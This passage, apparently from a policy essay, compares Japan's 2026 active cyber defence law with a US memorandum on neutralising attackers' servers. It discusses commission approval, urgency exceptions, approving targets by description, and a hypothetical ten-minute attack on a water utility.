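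The police deal with most attacks, and the military joins them when an attack is serious enough to affect national security, according to Jiji Press's *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始＝警察・自衛隊が「無害化」*. They may enter a server that attackers are using and "neutralise" it. @IT's *政府が「攻撃元サーバ」に踏み込む 10月始動「能動的サイバー防御」で何が変わる？* (2026) explains that this means steps such as deleting malicious programs or changing settings to lock the attackers out, not destroying the server. If the server is a relay, its owner may be better off afterwards, as with the FBI's court-approved clean-ups.

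Japan's law still lets officers act earlier than they usually would in a counterattack, before an attack has caused any damage. A senior official told TV Asahi that the new power was comparable, in cyberspace, to the ability to strike enemy bases (*「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置*, 2026).

Most of the servers will probably be abroad. The Japanese police traced 99.4% of the attack-related traffic they observed in 2024 to foreign internet addresses, according to a government outline of the acts, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025). Some of those addresses may have been relays. The amended police law also requires the police to consult the foreign minister if a server is outside Japan.

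An independent commission must approve each neutralisation beforehand. Hiroko Kondo, a former head of the Sapporo High Court, leads it, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. If there is no time to get approval, officers may act first but must notify the commission afterwards. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* questions how effective and independent the commission will be. Still, its members don't carry out operations, whereas the American directors belong to the departments that run them.

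Jiji Press and The Straits Times report that the police and military powers both took effect on 1 October 2026, but @IT reports that only the military's did, with the police provisions due by November. The wider collection of communications data will not start until autumn 2027, so for the first year officers will have the power to enter servers without the full monitoring system that the government designed to help find those servers.

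### Approving a server or a kind of server

The American memorandum requires approval of every "package" but doesn't define the word. Cooper and Chertoff think it probably means a proposal that identifies the targets and the method. A package might list three servers by address, or it might only describe the targets, for example as "any server that sends commands to this malware", so that software has to find them. The public text doesn't rule out such a description or set a time limit for an approval.

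In Japan, officials make part of the decision for a whole "campaign" of attacks at once. Japan's National Security Council adopted guidelines in December 2025, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (2025), under which it discusses a policy for the campaign. A campaign means repeated attacks by a particular group on particular organisations or industries, using particular methods or equipment. The policy can cover servers that nobody has found yet, but officers still need the commission's approval to act. It is unclear whether the commission could approve servers by description or only ones that the police have already identified.

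A list of named servers soon goes out of date. Suppose a gang uses 20 servers and keeps each for five days on average, with the same chance of dropping it on any day. The share still in use after t days is e^(−t/5), so about 11 of the 20 would still be in use three days after officials approve the list, and about one after two weeks. The other 19 might by then be doing ordinary work for their owners or new customers. If an approval lasted two weeks, someone would need to check each server again just before acting.

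A description covers each new server as soon as the gang starts using it. But it also covers relays such as the clinic's server, and it leaves the software to select the individual target. This may be acceptable if the software only deletes the malware, as it was when judges let the FBI clean up computers that met a description, but it is much harder to defend if the software wipes the server.

Officials could limit the risk by approving a description for only 48 hours and at most five servers. They could also require a person to review any server that appears to belong to a business or public institution. That would slow the response to some servers, including many relays.

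Japan's amended law also lets a specially designated officer order a computer's administrator, or others involved, to take protective steps. The National Police Agency used a simplified procedure to assess this power in its *規制の事前評価書* (2025) because the people affected and the content of the orders would vary too much from one attack to another to define in advance. A programmer writing rules for an automatic system would face the same difficulty.

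### An attack that lasts ten minutes

Suppose attackers use a server abroad to shut down a water company's pumps, starting at noon and finishing at 12:10. At 12:01 the company's software blocks that server without needing approval, but at 12:03 the attackers switch to one nobody has seen before.

In the United States, a participating company's software might have a package ready by 12:04. The directors would then have six minutes to consult each other and the other agencies, consider whether anyone might be hurt, and sign, which would almost certainly be too little time. The memorandum has no exception for urgency. A company that discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure must notify the Center, but this duty doesn't permit it to strike. The government could still use any other powers it has, which the memorandum leaves unchanged.

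If the directors had approved the first server a week earlier, the company's software could have disabled it as soon as the attack began, provided that their instructions allowed this. That approval would not have covered the new server. If they had approved a description that fitted both servers, the software could have disabled the new one at 12:04 without anyone having looked at it. The public text doesn't forbid this, though the classified annex or the missing procedures may.

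In Japan, the commission would also be unlikely to decide by 12:10, but an officer could use the urgency exception to act without prior approval and report to the commission later. The law gives this power to police officers and members of the Self-Defense Forces, so, read strictly, it doesn't let software decide alone, even in urgent cases.

In practice it might come close. The officer has six minutes to understand the evidence, enter an unfamiliar server and lock the attackers out. Nobody can do all of that by hand, so software would have to prepare the operation. If the officer sees a recommendation at 12:05 and confirms it at 12:06, human judgement may add as little as it did in the Patriot control station. Consulting the foreign minister would also be difficult in that time, unless the two sides had agreed beforehand how to handle such a case.

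The exception could become the normal procedure if most attacks end before the commission can decide. Suppose the commission needs two hours and 80 of every 100 serious attacks are over sooner. Officers could then claim urgency and act without prior approval in those 80 cases. A faster commission would help, perhaps one with a member always on call. Some recent intruders took less than three hours to go from choosing an organisation to gaining privileged access, according to an FBI warning described in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. If the police noticed such an intrusion early, a two-hour decision could come in time, but a one-hour decision would leave them more time to check the server.

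If the water company could run its pumps by hand or disconnect them from the internet at 12:04, the police could wait until that afternoon to ask the commission about the new server. If software tried those steps first and recorded the results, the commission could later check whether the officer could have waited.
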